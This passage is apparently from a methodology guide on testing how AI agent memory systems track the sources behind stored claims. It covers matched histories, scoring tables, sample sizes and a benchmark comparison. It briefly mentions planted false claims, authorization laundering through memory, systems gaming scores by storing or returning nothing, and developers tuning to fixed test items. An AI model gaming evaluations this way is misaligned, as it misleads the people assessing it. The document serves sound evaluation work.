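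These results come from only six invented users, although the reversal also appeared when a model from another company judged the answers. The top place at week 9 is less certain, because the first judge preferred the combined design and the second preferred the whole history. Spencer also built the combined design and has released it as software, but settled the design before generating the long histories.

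To test provenance, the script also needs the rules that connect facts, as in MemDerive. The text needs a stricter check than Spencer's, which checks for missing facts but not for facts that the writing model added. An added fact could give a claim a witness that the answer key lacks.

A tester can catch such additions by giving a strong model selected parts of the history. The model should be able to derive the claim from each witness alone, but not from the history that remains after the tester removes one event from every witness.

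### Matched histories and repeated consolidation

AuthMem-Bench changes who states a claim and keeps everything else the same. To test independence, a tester can instead vary where a second speaker learned the claim. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that five agents repeating a claim may each have discovered it independently or all copied one stale note. A single agent can also mislead itself by repeatedly writing the same information back to memory. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) introduces MEchoBench to test this. One source came to look like several, and the effect persisted after both a correction and 30 further queries.

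The copies should include rewordings. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested when a second source leads a system to store a claim. A rule that detected copies by surface similarity never accepted a verbatim copy, but it accepted reworded copies of false claims in 72% of configurations. A version that received the true record of which sources copied which accepted no copies of either kind, but it still accepted 95% of false claims from independent sources.

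The evaluation should require the memory system to identify for itself which records were copied from the same source. The remedy in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* relied on benchmark labels for this information, so its success doesn't show that a system could identify those records without the labels.

Next, the system consolidates the history at least three times, and the tester saves a copy of the memory after each round. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) looks for the first update after which the memory permits something that the official record forbids. The same search can find the first consolidation that broke a claim's history. The study also gives a second copy of the memory the same number of updates, but without meaningful content. If both copies lose a source, rewriting alone can cause the loss.

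Ordinary software bugs can also corrupt the record of a claim's support. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), one product's consolidation step rebuilt the metadata of merged entries from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the count of supporting sources. A separate bug counted an entry twice whenever the model repeated its number. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge, and any tester with access to the records can do the same.

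### What the store holds and what the agent sees

Where a system exposes its records, the tester can read $R(c)$ directly, which is more reliable than going by the documentation. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that some handle withdrawn records differently from what their documentation describes. Zep returned withdrawn records in its search results but left out the flag that marked them as withdrawn. The researchers found the flag by looking in the store, which an ordinary application can't do. An evaluation should therefore report separately what the store contains and what reaches the agent.

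If the tester can't inspect the memory store, they can still question the agent and infer its witnesses from withdrawals, but they usually can't test record accuracy. They should then report record accuracy as "not measured" instead of zero. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that made no model calls from one that doesn't report them.

### One item from input to scores

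The launch example makes a complete test item with two histories. Both contain the vendor's email (e1), Ana's rule (e2), a calendar of working days and a note that another supplier will deliver banners on 3 March. The agent calculates the launch date and posts it to the team. Ben then writes, "Launch is on 10 March" (e3). In the first history he adds, "I agreed it with the retailer last month." In the second he adds, "I saw it in the agent's update." The witnesses are {e1, e2} and {e3} in the first history, but only {e1, e2} in the second.

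Suppose a system stores the launch date when Ana's message arrives, labels it "told by a user", and later adds Ben's message to a flat list of sources. It keeps a claim as long as any listed source remains and never recalculates it. After three consolidations, the list is still intact. The tester then makes each change below on a fresh copy of the memory and asks the system when the launch is.

| Change | Correct if Ben is independent | Correct if Ben repeats the agent | System's answer in both |
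|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 March | 10 March | 10 March |
| The vendor withdraws the delivery date | 10 March | Unknown | 10 March |
| Ben withdraws his message | 10 March | 10 March | 10 March |
| The vendor and Ben both withdraw | Unknown | Unknown | 10 March |
| The vendor moves delivery to 5 March | Conflict: 10 or 12 March | 12 March | 10 March |
| The banner supplier withdraws its date | 10 March | 10 March | 10 March |

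The system kept the date in all ten cases, which was right in the five where the date should stand and wrong in the other five. Scoring the two kinds of change separately makes this clear, whereas a combined score of five out of ten might look like partial success.

| Property | Ben independent | Ben repeats | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source identification | Fail | Fail | The agent calculated the date, but the label is "told" |
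| Sufficiency | Pass | Pass | The list includes e1 and e2 |
| Relevance | Pass | Fail | A repetition adds no support |
| Independence | Fail | Pass | The list merges two lines of support in the first history, but the second has only one |
| Record accuracy | Fail | Fail | The list gives e3 as a source, although the system wrote the claim before e3 arrived |
| Change response: claim should stand | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | The system never drops the date |
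| Change response: claim should change | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | The system never drops or updates the date |
| Persistence | Pass | Pass | Consolidation left the list intact |

This system passes on independence in the second history only by luck, because it never separates lines of support. An item should therefore earn credit for a property only if the system passes in both histories. This rule also denies credit to a more careful system that always records {{e1, e2}, {e3}}. That record is correct when Ben is independent, but when he is repeating the agent, it leads the system to keep the date after the vendor's withdrawal.

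*Stored Is Not Supported* offers a stricter definition of independence. Follow each of two records back to its original sources, and call these sets $R_u$ and $R_v$. The records are independent only if

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \quad R_v \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

The calculation has the sources {e1, e2}. Ben's message has {e3} if he is independent, and {e1, e2} if he is repeating the agent. Under this definition, two calculations from different delivery notices would not be independent if both used Ana's rule, although each would have its own witness. The stricter definition suits decisions about how much to trust a claim, while witnesses determine whether the claim survives a withdrawal.

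### Rules for scoring

A claim that the system never stored has no record to score, so the evaluation should report the share of omitted claims and score the records of the rest. Reporting omissions matters because AuthMem-Bench showed that a system can avoid every source error by storing nothing. The persistence score should likewise count only properties that passed after the first write, so that a system gets no credit for preserving a bad record.

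Any valid witness should count as sufficient. MemDerive compares citations with the best-matching witness, and the same method works here if it requires a complete witness instead of half of one. For change response, an answer should count only if the system also answered correctly before the change, as in MEME.

An evaluation should score the claims a system wrongly keeps separately from those it wrongly drops. StateChangeBench, the 50-case test from Wang and colleagues that accompanies StateGraph, reports both. When they removed StateGraph's check for a second line of support, the rate of wrongly dropped claims rose from 5.2% to 21.0%.

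Every evaluation should also include a negative control, a memory that holds "Launch is on 10 March" and nothing about its history. After the vendor's withdrawal, this control gives the agent the same text in both histories, but the correct answers differ. If the agent answers "10 March" with probability $p$, it gets both histories right with probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If the control scores clearly above 25% on such pairs, something in the questions reveals the answer. A positive control should receive the true witnesses. If the agent still fails, the item may be faulty or the answering model too weak.

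Code can score most of this protocol, since dates and source identifiers have exact values. A model has to judge the rest, such as whether a reworded memory still expresses the same claim, and different judges can give very different scores. Spencer's two judges agreed on 87.9% of 8,985 answers. The first judge accepted 1,029 answers that the second rejected, while the reverse happened 54 times.

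A tester should have people label a sample of answers and report how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. For MEME, Jung and colleagues compared their judge with one author's labels on 144 answers and found 98.6% agreement. Testers should also check automatic detectors. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* tests its detector on 17 known cases, including planted problems and clean examples, and stops the whole run if any result is unexpected.

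### How many items?

Suppose one system passes 80% of items and another passes 70%. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of items per group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

This assumes that each system gets different items. If both get the same items, what matters is the share $d$ on which one passes and the other fails:

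$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[d - (p_1-p_2)^2\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the systems differ on 20% of items, about 150 are enough. If their results are unrelated, $d$ is 38% and pairing saves nothing.

Judge error increases the number of items needed. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would turn true accuracies of 80% and 70% into measured accuracies of 78% and 69.5%. If each group uses separate items, the tester would then need about 420 per group. Testing seven properties also raises the chance of at least one false positive, to 30% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by seven corrects for this but raises the requirement from 290 items per group to about 460.

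Repeated runs of the same item don't count as independent items. Spencer's graph memory resisted 14 planted false claims in three runs each. With no failures in 14 independent items, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Treating the 42 runs as separate items would give a misleading limit of 7%. Items that share a history aren't fully independent either. With ten items per history and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the tester needs almost twice as many items as if they were independent.

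The tester should settle these choices before seeing any results, as *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) did, and should keep complete logs. Wang and colleagues can no longer say how many runs each StateChangeBench result combines, because their records don't show it.

### What the newer tests cover

The ratings in the table cover the design of each test, not its size or quality. "Tests" means the test measures the property directly, and "partly" means it would catch only some failures. FALLOUT is the benchmark of safety checks that accompanies Tether. The second-source test is the study of copied, reworded and independent sources, and the life-script test is Spencer's.

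| Test | Source identification | Sufficiency | Relevance | Independence | Record accuracy | Change response | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DerivAudit | Partly | Tests | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| AuthMem-Bench | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MEME | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| RECON | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| MemDerive | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
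| StateChangeBench | No | No | No | Partly | No | Tests | No |
| FALLOUT | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| MEchoBench | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Second-source test | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Life-script test | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

None of them tests record accuracy. The closest experiments change a source and examine the output, but they test answers with citations, not memory writes.

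### Trade-offs

Invented histories make exact answer keys possible, but they are tidier than real ones, as Spencer acknowledges. In real histories, people contradict themselves and leave rules unstated, and nobody knows every witness. An evaluation could reasonably test all seven properties on invented histories and use DerivAudit's method to audit a smaller sample of real memories for sufficiency.

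The full protocol is expensive. With 290 items, two histories per item and six questions per history, each system must answer 3,480 questions per run. Copying the memory before each change avoids rebuilding it, but some hosted products may not allow this. Judging can also take more model calls than answering. In Spencer's original study, judging took about 15,000 of the 34,000 calls, against 12,700 for answering. Scoring dates and sources with code would avoid many of the judging calls.

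Keeping sources also conflicts with privacy. A user may want an email deleted, but a reviewer then can't check whether it supports a claim. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a system that holds each remembered fact in a keyword index, a store organised by time and a store of embeddings. Each has its own step for erasing the fact and proving that it is gone. Source links add another place to check when a fact is erased. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to correct and delete the links as well as the memories.

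One compromise is to delete the source's text but keep an identifier. The agent could still work out which claims depended on the source, but nobody could recheck whether the source supported them. Even an identifier can reveal sensitive information, such as which clinic a claim came from.

A privacy test should also check that a derived claim never reaches someone who was not allowed to see its sources. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* includes such checks. In its main trial, no forbidden item reached the model in 200,000 attempts. The study also tested whether people could still retrieve what they were entitled to see, because a system could pass the leak checks by returning nothing.

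Developers will tune their systems to whatever the evaluation rewards. If it rewards citations, a system can write each claim first and then attach a suitable passage. This improves sufficiency and relevance but not record accuracy. Change response is harder to fake because the agent has to behave correctly in both matched histories.

Developers could still learn a fixed set of items, so the tester should keep some private and replace them regularly. Starting from a specification also makes replacement easier because, as Gao and colleagues note for MemDerive, a program can generate new scenarios of the same design when the old ones may have entered a model's training data.
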